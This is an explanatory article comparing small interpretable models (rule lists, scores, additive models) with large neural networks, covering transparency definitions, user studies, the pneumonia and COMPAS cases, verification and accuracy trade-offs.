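# Small inspectable models and large trained networks: transparency, data needs and verification

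## What is a small inspectable model, and how does it differ from a large trained network?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a patient's age and weight or the words of a sentence, and returns a prediction. A training procedure chooses the parameters so that the predictions fit a set of past cases. Some trained models are small enough to write on an index card, and a doctor can calculate their predictions by hand. Others, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks with millions to trillions of parameters, which nobody reads one by one.

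A small inspectable model is a learned model that a person can read in full and whose every parameter or rule has a stated meaning. A large gradient-trained network is a neural network with many parameters, each of which training has adjusted in small steps to reduce error. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, start from the axiom that learned models differ from the equations scientists write by hand only in size. Size matters a great deal, but a small inspectable model must also have parts with stated meanings. A model can meet either condition without the other, and much of the disagreement about which models are "interpretable" comes from such cases.

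### The main small forms

Researchers have no agreed definition of an interpretable model. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports broad agreement that rules, scores, regressions and decision trees are comprehensible if they have few parameters.

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies decides the output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives an example that the CORELS algorithm learned from court records in Broward County, Florida. Three of its rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. The only other rule predicts no arrest for everyone else.

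A decision tree tests a condition at each branch point and gives a prediction at each end point, called a leaf. A reader follows a single path from top to bottom. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a rule list is a one-sided tree, and that anyone can turn a tree into a rule list by writing each path as a rule.

A points score assigns a small whole number to each fact about a case, and the user adds up the numbers and compares the total with a threshold. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnea: 4 points for age 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. A patient with a total above 1 is sent for testing. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she is sent for testing.

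An additive model replaces the points with curves, one for each input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, g is a fixed function that puts it on a scale where contributions add, and each f is a curve that a reader can plot and inspect by itself. If every curve is flat except for a few whole-number steps, the model is a points score. One input cannot change another's effect unless the designer adds a term for that pair.

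All four can look like rules of thumb that an expert wrote down. They are learned models all the same, and Rudin gives the kind of objective that produces them: among all models of the chosen form, find the one that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where size might be the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The search is hard because rules come whole. No one can nudge a rule list slightly and see whether it improves, so an algorithm such as CORELS relies on theorems that exclude large parts of the search space at once.

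### How gradient training sets a network's weights

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, applies a simple nonlinear function (commonly one that replaces negative values with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which usually start out random and are adjusted in small steps during training.

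Training then repeats one cycle. The network makes a prediction for a training case, and a formula scores the error. Calculus supplies, for every weight, the derivative of that error: how fast the error would rise if that one weight increased slightly and the others stayed put. The procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error,

new weight = old weight − step size × derivative

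and goes on to the next case, or batch of cases. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, stress the scale of this: every connection between units has its own weight, and each pass needs a derivative for every one.

Nothing in the training cycle refers to what a weight stands for. In the apnea score, the form of the model fixed the meaning in advance, so the number beside "hypertension" is the points for hypertension whatever the data. Gradient training adjusts the weights only to reduce the final error, and the computation can be divided among them in any way that does so. Seet and colleagues describe a common result in large networks called superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units, so a single unit helps encode several unrelated concepts.

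### One loan applicant, two models

A worked case makes the difference concrete. Every number in it is invented. A lender wants to predict default from three facts about an applicant: missed payments in the past year (m), debt as a fraction of yearly income (d), and years in the current job (j). A learned rule list might read:

1. If m is 3 or more, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if j is 5 or more, predict repayment.
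3. Otherwise, if d is above 0.40, predict default.

If no rule applies, the list predicts repayment.

An applicant has missed one payment, owes 45% of a year's income and has been in the job for two years. Rule 1 does not apply because the applicant has missed fewer than three payments, and rule 2 does not apply either. Rule 3 applies because the debt is above 40% of income, so the model predicts default. The reader can also see that the prediction would have changed if the debt had been 40% or less, or if the applicant had been in the job three years longer.

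Now take a network with two hidden units, A and B, and the same inputs:

A = max(0, 0.8m + 1.5d − 0.3j + 0.1)

B = max(0, −0.5m + 2.0d + 0.2j − 0.4)

score = 1.2A − 0.7B − 0.3

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of default, and the lender predicts default if that probability is above one half. For the same applicant, A is 0.975, B is 0.4 and the score is 0.59, which gives a probability of 64%. The prediction is again default, and computing it took eight multiplications and eleven parameters.

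The 2.0 that multiplies debt in unit B is not a fact about loans, because it has a role only in combination with the other ten numbers. More debt raises the predicted risk through A but lowers it through B, which enters the score with a minus sign. For an applicant with no missed payments and ten years in the job, A is zero and only B is left, so doubling the debt from 45% to 90% of income *lowers* the predicted probability of default from 11% to 6%. The 2.0 could also be a different number, since multiplying all four numbers inside B by ten and dividing the 0.7 by ten would leave every prediction unchanged.

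A single training step shows how weights come to depend on one another in this way. Suppose the first applicant repaid. With the usual error formula for probabilities, the derivative for the debt weight inside A is the size of the overestimate times the weight that carries A to the output times the applicant's debt, which is 0.643 × 1.2 × 0.45, or about 0.35. With a step size of 0.1, the debt weight moves from 1.5 to about 1.465. The correction to one weight therefore depends on the current value of another, which also changes in the same step.

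### Three senses of "transparent"

Whether the eleven-parameter network counts as transparent depends on what "transparent" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) separated three senses of the word that other writers had treated as one.

*Simulatability* applies to the whole model and means that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. A person could do this for the loan network but not for a network with a billion weights. The definition is a little harder to apply to trees because, as Lipton observes, a tree's size can grow much faster than the work needed to use it. A tree twenty questions deep can have about a million leaves, but any one case meets only twenty questions, so a person could check every decision they were given without ever reading the whole model. Lipton concludes that no type of model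 is inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network.

A model has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The loan rule list has this property, but the loan network does not. Even a simple model lacks it if its inputs are obscure. When the inputs are clear, the meaning of a weight can still depend on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model (a plain weighted sum) relates flu to vaccination, and the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Clear parts can also combine into a model that is hard to understand. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) makes this point about RuleFit, which extracts many rules from a collection of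 trees and adds them with weights. According to the paper, each rule is clear, but the weighted sum is less clear than a plain rule list.

*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the learning procedure. For linear models, training provably reaches a unique solution, even on previously unseen data. Deep learning had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. This kind of transparency has little to do with whether a person can read the model, since a linear model with a million inputs has the guarantee but is too large to hold in mind.

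Later writers have not always distinguished the three. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems wrong. The loan network is a counterexample, and the Alignment Forum overview *Interpretability in ML* describes a real one, a decision tree three questions deep that sorts images of digits by the brightness of individual pixels. Anyone can step through the tree, but the overview could not explain why training had picked those pixels. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps all three names but defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the calculation from input to output. By that definition, any network with published weights would qualify, so the term would no longer distinguish small inspectable models from large trained networks.

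### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

People can still try to explain an unreadable model afterwards, but Rudin distinguishes these post hoc explanations from interpretable models. An interpretable model is one whose form its designers have constrained so that people can follow it, and it serves as its own explanation. A post hoc explanation is a separate product, typically a second, simpler model that approximates the first. (Gambhir and colleagues use "explainability" differently, to mean the ability to connect a model to existing scientific knowledge.) Rudin also says that a function can be a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because it is a trade secret. COMPAS, a risk tool that United States courts use for bail and parole, is a black box because its function is secret. Based on its documentation, she thinks it would be interpretable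 if the company published it.

Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the model on every input and in what it computes would be the model itself. The original would then be unnecessary, and it would have been interpretable all along. An explanation that someone needs must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and the person relying on it generally cannot tell where.

Suppose an auditor uses the rule list to explain the network in the loan example. Both predict that the first applicant will default, and the reason given in the list is debt above 40% of income. But if the applicant pays the debt down to 38%, the network's probability of default is still 64% after rounding. With no debt at all it would be 51%, and the lender would still refuse. The rule list therefore matches the network's decision but gives the wrong cause for it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica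 made this mistake about COMPAS when it fitted a simple model to the tool's scores, with race as an input, and concluded that the tool depended on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple model that uses race can approximate the scores of a tool that doesn't use it.

The argument is hard to fault against an explanation that claims to be complete, but it is weaker against partial explanations. The statement "the predicted risk never falls when missed payments rise" is true of the loan network for every applicant, as a short proof below shows, yet the statement is not the network. Seet and colleagues cite a formal version of the idea, in which a simplified causal account of a network is faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the network's internals. Such an account can omit detail and still be right about what it covers.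 In practice, the record at the time of Rudin's paper was poor. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) judged that most available methods would produce, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading" explanations. Lipton is warier of explanations that merely sound plausible than of post hoc explanation as a whole, which he notes is the only kind of interpretability humans offer for their own decisions.

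### Testing, verification and ablation

People can learn how a model behaves without explaining why it behaves that way. Testing means running the model on chosen cases and counting failures, so it doesn't show how the model behaves on other cases. Verification means proving mathematically that the model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. The precise statement of that property is called the specification.

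One specification for the loan models is that, for all applicants, raising the number of missed payments while holding debt and job fixed never lowers the predicted risk. The rule list satisfies this because missed payments appear only in rule 1, so raising them can only cause rule 1 to apply, and rule 1 predicts default. The proof for the network is slightly longer. Each of its two units is either on or at zero, which gives four combinations. Each extra missed payment changes the score by 1.31 when both units are on, 0.96 when only A is on, 0.35 when only B is on, and 0 when neither is on. None of these changes is negative and the score never jumps, so the network also satisfies the specification.

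The same specification with debt in place of missed payments holds for the rule list but not for the network, as the applicant with ten years in the job showed. Testing could easily have missed this, because a lender who tested only applicants with at least one missed payment and at most two years in the job would never find a violation, however many they tested. The network does satisfy a weaker specification, that more debt never turns a predicted default into a predicted repayment. Unit A must be on for any prediction of default, and while A is on, more debt raises the score.

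Ablation instead probes the inside of the model: the investigator removes or freezes a part and sees what changes. Setting unit B to zero raises the first applicant's probability of default from 64% to 70%, and that of the applicant with ten years in the job from 11% to 43%. B therefore affects both predictions, the second much more than the first. These results alone do not show what B represents, and they cover only the inputs tested.

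### Parameter count, readability and provability

It is tempting to treat "small", "readable" and "provable" as one property, since a three-rule list has all three. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives the neatest reason to resist. He shows that the function

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

can reproduce any dataset to any chosen precision, with α as its only learned parameter (τ is a constant that sets the precision). The trick is to write all the data points one after another in binary and store them in the digits of α. For 1,000 points at 8 bits each, α needs about 2,400 decimal digits. The model has one parameter, and reading it amounts to reading the raw data in code. It also predicts nothing beyond the data, as Boué is the first to say. Counting parameters says little unless one also asks how much each of them holds.

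It is also possible to prove a property of a model without understanding all of its parts. The property about missed payments could be proved, although no one had given unit B a meaning, because two units have only four on-off combinations. Fifty units have about 10¹⁵, too many to check one at a time, so proof by enumerating cases becomes impractical as models grow.

A large model can still be easy to verify if its form guarantees the property being checked. Rudin and colleagues describe an additive model in which each curve is a sum of upward steps whose weights are constrained to be zero or more, so no curve can fall as its input rises. The proof is the same length for ten steps as for ten thousand, although ten thousand steps would be tedious to read.

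## Can people understand and use a small model?

Whether a model is simulatable depends on what people can do with it, so researchers have tested weighted sums, trees and rules on people, mostly members of the public recruited online. In the largest set of experiments, participants who could see the workings of a very small model were better at predicting its output, but they were no better at judging when to rely on it and sometimes worse at catching its mistakes.

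### Experiments with apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the square footage) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost all of them, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

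The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model as a comparison group. After ten practice apartments, those with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between their guess and the prediction measured how well they could simulate the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the prediction measured how closely they followed it.

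The last two apartments were included because both models would price them too high. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, almost as much as its floor area did at $1,000 per square foot.

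Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model simulated it best, as the researchers expected. However, on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the eight-input black box did. On average, people's adjustments made their estimates less accurate than the model's, so following it more closely would have helped. On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who could not. Participants who saw all eight weights did worst at simulating the model and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

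A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. The third, with 1,000 people, asked for an estimate of every price before participants had seen any model. The researchers could then calculate how far each person moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes their estimate to $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the two-input model with visible weights as for the eight-input black box. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

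Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layouts, and that writing down their own guess first had made them look at each apartment properly. The fourth experiment tested this on 800 people by warning half of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they had not been warned, but there was no significant difference among those who had. The problem therefore seems to be attention rather than understanding, at least for laypeople pricing apartments with one kind of model.

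The researchers also make a point in favour of transparency, which is that they could design the traps because they had read the bathroom weight and seen where it would go wrong. Reading the model exposed a flaw to people who were looking for one, but did not help people who were busy using it. In a pilot study, participants who had seen the two-input model's weights began to give estimates close to its predictions before they saw those predictions, presumably because they had learned its price per bathroom and per square foot. People who have learned a model in this way are a less independent check on it.

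### How size affects speed and accuracy

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had people work through models by hand. They recruited 1,000 participants and analysed the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had tried. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a very small neural network, each with two to five inputs. For the regression and the network, participants did each multiplication and addition in an on-screen form. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, this time without a form. All answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

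| Model | Correct on the original case | Correct after a small change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Most researchers would have predicted this ranking, but the scores are low. More than a third of participants got the weighted sum wrong even with a form to guide them. On the original case the regression and the network did not differ significantly, which makes sense because both are arithmetic when worked through on a form. The network differed on the changed case, where participants did no better than chance with it. The eleven-parameter loan network may be simulatable in principle, but these results suggest that many people would get it wrong.

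Slack and colleagues also counted the comparisons and arithmetic steps that each case required. In their example tree, a case ending at depth five takes 17 steps and one ending at depth ten takes 32. Participants took longer on cases with more steps, whatever the kind of model, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of steps rose. Participants struggled with models that required more than about 100 steps, but only the networks required that many, so the study cannot separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the model type.

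Length caused fewer problems in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The researchers wrote sets of two to ten rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each extra rule added about a second to the response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. Naming and defining a recurring combination of conditions, instead of writing it out inside the rules, added a further 8 to 13 seconds. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. However, the researchers analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, after excluding nearly all the others for failing practice questions. They think many were rushing to get paid. The results therefore suggest that people who can already follow short rules can also follow ten of them, but more slowly.

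Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 participants weights, a decision tree or both, and asked them to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six inputs. Weights helped most with wine, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. Participants found the tree harder to use from memory than when they could see it. They also found it harder to say which change would reverse a prediction than to make the prediction. Some mistakes may have occurred because the weights and the tree only approximated the network. Even so, the results are evidence against ranking one form above the other for every task, and Rawshan and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of rules with weights also conflict.

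Evidence on additive models is thinner. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 participants learned to read plots in which an input's curve can depend on other inputs. They answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. This shows that people can learn to read these plots, but it does not show what they would do with a clinical model that has fifty such plots.

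### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. Another method learned rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

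The team asked the project's doctors about the rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real (Caruana, 2017, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*). People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted those with pneumonia, often directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home could have denied people with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

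The researchers were confident that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew of ways to repair this, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but decided against using the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression, which was less accurate. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could correct that by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive number.

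Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with an additive model trained on the records of 9,847 patients. The model had one graph for each of 46 inputs, plus ten heat maps for pairs of inputs. In the asthma graph, having asthma again lowered the predicted risk. An editor could delete that graph, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the other 55 terms. The researchers had also centred every graph on an average of zero, so deleting one would not shift the average risk score.

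By then the asthma effect had been known for twenty years. The additive model showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana later added heart disease. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had been prompted to ask about them. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive care was again the cause, but they had not confirmed it. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and they found no recorded values in that range, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

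Caruana points out that whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the pattern, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. He also warns against deleting the asthma column before training, probably because related inputs, such as wheezing, would then absorb part of the effect, where it would be harder to see.

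### Flaws that no expert recognises

The flaw in the asthma rule was easy to spot. In Caruana's words, "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule." The case shows that people can find a flaw by reading a model when they already know which way an effect should go. It doesn't measure how many plausible-looking flaws go unnoticed.

Even the builders of the same model were unsure how to explain parts of it. Its curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86, but the graph doesn't show why. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might reflect different treatment of the very old or be an accident of the data.

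Experts can also be too ready to find an explanation. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a physician editing an additive model of which children should receive treatment for sepsis. The physician removed a peak in risk at a body temperature of 96°F, which had no physiological explanation, and flattened a dip at 103 to 104°F that might have reflected delayed treatment. The edited model kept another oddity, predicting the lowest risk at about five breaths per minute below the normal rate for the child's age. Wang and colleagues thought this made sense because healthy adults breathe more slowly than the official range suggests. The curve may still be right, but their explanation was about adults and the patients were children.

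Accuracy on new patients from the same hospital cannot show whether a term like the one for asthma needs correcting, because those patients received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data. Correcting the term could even make the model look less accurate.

People can also catch an effect that points in the wrong direction without reading the model. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes a model of bladder cancer recurrence with an inverted effect. Standard accuracy checks did not reveal it, and neither did SHAP, a post hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs. The paper recommends that clinicians write down in advance which way each effect should go and then check the model against that list, which it estimates would take an afternoon. This check does not require a readable model and would have caught the asthma effect,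 but it would miss any problem that nobody thought to list. Readable models have an advantage there, since someone found the gap in the heart-rate data only by looking at the graph.

### Coefficients and correlated inputs

Even a two-input model can mislead a careful reader. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. Suppose that s is the quantity to predict, d is unrelated noise, and the model has two inputs:

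x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The perfect model is x₁ − x₂, with weights of 1 and −1. The weights are the same size, so x₂ looks as important as x₁, but x₂ alone contains no information about s. Subtracting it helps because it cancels the noise in x₁. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. In an invented case, one patient's reading of 145 is 10 points above their age group's average of 135, while a younger patient's reading of 140 is 25 points above their group's average of 115. A good model gives the younger patient the higher risk, which requires a negative weight on age. A reader could easily take that weight to mean that growing older protects against the disease.

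One remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) attributes this method to Haufe and colleagues. In the two-input example, if s and d are independent, the covariance is the variance of s for x₁ and zero for x₂. The covariances show which inputs carry information about the prediction, while the weights show how the model calculates it. But the covariances depend on the data, so nobody can work them out from the model alone.

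The problem also appeared in the apartment experiments. The eight-input model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to compensate for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this may have made participants distrust the model. Additive models have the same problem. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the graphs of correlated inputs. Correlation also limits editing, because if the wheezing graph already includes some of the effect of asthma patients' better care, deleting the asthma graph won't remove that part.

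### When trees and rules become too long to read

None of these experiments establishes a size at which a model stops being readable. Caruana and colleagues would show experts every term of a model if it had fewer than 100 terms. Their second model, which predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days, had 4,456. They presented it by listing, for each of three patients, the six terms that raised that patient's risk the most. This is a reasonable way to explain a prediction but not to audit the model, because reviewers would miss a harmful term that rarely ranks in the top six.

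Trees have a similar problem because, as Seet and colleagues note, they grow large and cumbersome when there are many inputs. A single path can also mislead. According to *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), paths in decision trees can contain any number of redundant conditions. This happens even in the three-rule loan list. An applicant with one missed payment, two years in the job and debt at 35% of income passes all three rules, so the list predicts repayment. The path appears to give three reasons: few missed payments, less than five years in the job and low debt. But time in the job is irrelevant, because the prediction would be the same if this applicant had been there twenty years.

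Collections of weighted rules are even harder to understand. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examined three methods that produce them and found that rules about the same inputs can apply to the same case with opposite signs. For example, one rule might raise an applicant's predicted risk if their debt is above 30% of income, while another lowers it if their debt is above 40% and they have been in their job a long time. Neither rule alone shows how debt affects the model's prediction overall.

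### Checking a single decision by hand

Small models do reliably offer a way to check individual decisions. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer may want to confirm that the score was calculated correctly and argue about how much it would change if a fact about the client were different.

For example, the 65-year-old woman with hypertension had a sleep apnea score of 2, one point over the threshold for testing. If someone had recorded hypertension by mistake, her correct score would be −2, too low for testing. She could find the error and see its effect without knowing any statistics. Correlated inputs don't affect this check, because she is checking the calculation rather than interpreting the weights. The error rates in Slack and colleagues' experiment suggest that a second person should repeat the calculation.

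Such a check doesn't cover how the inputs were produced. The pneumonia model used findings from chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. If a hospital had a neural network read the X-rays, the model's graphs could look the same, but a patient could no longer trace how the hospital had arrived at the finding. A decision can also be unsound even when the arithmetic is correct. An asthmatic patient who checked the logistic regression's low risk score before anyone had edited the model would have found no error in the sum.

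## How much accuracy does a small model give up?

A model that people can check is of limited use if it makes many more mistakes than one they can't check. The difference in accuracy depends mainly on the inputs. On tables of meaningful facts, such as age or missed payments, readable models are usually a little less accurate than the best alternatives, and sometimes just as accurate. On images and sound, simple models of the raw data are much less accurate.

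Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, where she says complex models such as deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists. (Boosted trees are sums of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.) A diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as interpretability rises, but she points out that it isn't based on data. She also thinks published comparisons exaggerate the differences, because reviewers tend to reject papers that report small gains. This gives researchers a reason to pick favourable datasets and tune competing methods badly.

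Some of Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition asking entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted default as well as black boxes did, and an additive model she and her colleagues entered won a prize.

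### Rule lists against COMPAS

Her best-known example is COMPAS, the proprietary risk score. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) compared it with rule lists that CORELS had learned from Broward County records. The records, 6,907 of them complete, covered people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict whether a person would face a new criminal charge within two years, and 46% did. The researchers split the records into ten parts and tested a list on each part after learning it from the other nine.

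In seven of the ten rounds, CORELS found the three-rule list given earlier, except that the second rule covered people aged 21 or 22 instead of 21 to 23. In the other three rounds, the list had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. COMPAS was correct for 66.0% of people and the rule lists for 66.5%. The difference is three or four people in a test group of about 690, easily small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers limited CORELS to age and priors, it produced the same two-rule list in all ten rounds. That list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three. It was also about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions.

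The two models also made similar mistakes. Both wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black people than for white people, although the rule lists used only age, sex and priors. Angelino and colleagues note that, on average, the Black people in these records were younger and had longer criminal histories.

### What the tie leaves open

Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time, so both models improved on that by only about 12 percentage points. Angelino and colleagues concede that justice data do not currently support highly accurate predictions. If no model can get much more than two-thirds of these predictions right with the available data, a tie here is weak evidence about tasks where the best models are right 95% of the time.

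COMPAS is also an odd stand-in for a large trained network because, according to Rudin, experts designed it by hand. The tie shows that secrecy and 130 questions added no accuracy in Broward County, but not how accurate a more complex learned model could have been there.

Angelino and colleagues tested eight other learning algorithms on the same records, including random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. None differed significantly from CORELS in accuracy. However, the eight did not include a neural network, and the researchers ran most of them with default settings. They also gave the algorithms only coarse yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a person was aged 21 to 22. An algorithm given only an age band cannot find patterns in exact ages, so the more flexible methods had little chance to do better.

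The algorithms' results did differ on another task in the same paper. Using records of police stops in New York, the researchers predicted whether officers would find a weapon on a person they frisked or searched. Officers found one in about 5% of cases, so a model that always predicted "no weapon" would have been about 95% accurate without finding any weapons. The researchers therefore counted weapons found and false alarms separately. Logistic regression and two more complex methods found the largest share of weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS found a middling share with relatively few false alarms. Which is better depends on how one weighs missed weapons against needless searches, a trade-off that a single accuracy figure would hide.

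### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin has a more general argument, which she was working out formally with Semenova and Parr. It concerns what they call the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. The argument begins with the fact that a finite dataset can rarely single out one best model. Many quite different models fit it about equally well, and Rudin takes the similar scores of different algorithms as a sign that this happens often. If the set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably contains some that a simpler function could closely approximate. That simpler function would then be nearly as accurate as the best model, so it would belong to the set too.

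The argument gives a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for any particular dataset.

Noise strengthens the argument, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that a recording error reverses each outcome with probability q, whatever the inputs. A model that is right about a fraction a of the true outcomes will agree with the recorded ones at a rate of

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + (1 − 2q)a

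If a fraction q of the outcomes is reversed at random, the gap in measured accuracy between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2q. Suppose a complex model is right 95% of the time and a simple one 90%. With 30% of the outcomes reversed, their measured accuracies are 68% and 66%. The gap has fallen from five points to two, so with a tolerance of two points the simple model is now in the Rashomon set (the models whose accuracy is within the tolerance of the best model's).

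This makes the objection to the COMPAS comparison more precise, since the noise that lets a simple model catch up also keeps every model's score low. Whether the small measured gap is real depends on where the noise comes from. If some people's futures can't be predicted from the recorded facts, the gap is real. But if the records are wrong, for example because many crimes never lead to a charge, the simple model may be much worse than a complex one at predicting what people actually did, and the measured gap wouldn't show most of that difference.

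### Where the argument fails

The argument is weakest when there is little noise and the true pattern has no short form. Suppose an outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten yes-or-no facts are true, and every combination of facts is equally common. A model that ignores even one fact will be right only half the time. A person can state this pattern in one sentence, but a decision tree needs 1,024 leaves to get every case right, and no short rule list comes close. With an added column recording whether the number of true facts is odd, a single rule would be enough. Whether a simple model exists therefore depends on which inputs its builder provides.

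A Rashomon set can also be large without containing many models that predict differently, which the argument depends on. As in the loan network, rescaling the numbers in a unit can leave every prediction unchanged. A network has infinitely many rescaled copies like this, and none is easier to read than the original.

Rudin accepts that an accurate simple model can be hard to find even when one exists. On the police-stop data, which had only 46 candidate conditions, CORELS took less than a second to find a two-rule list and prove that it was the best when the penalty on length was high. With a penalty one-sixteenth as large, the best lists had six to ten rules, and the proof took about 27 minutes.

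### When the model moves somewhere new

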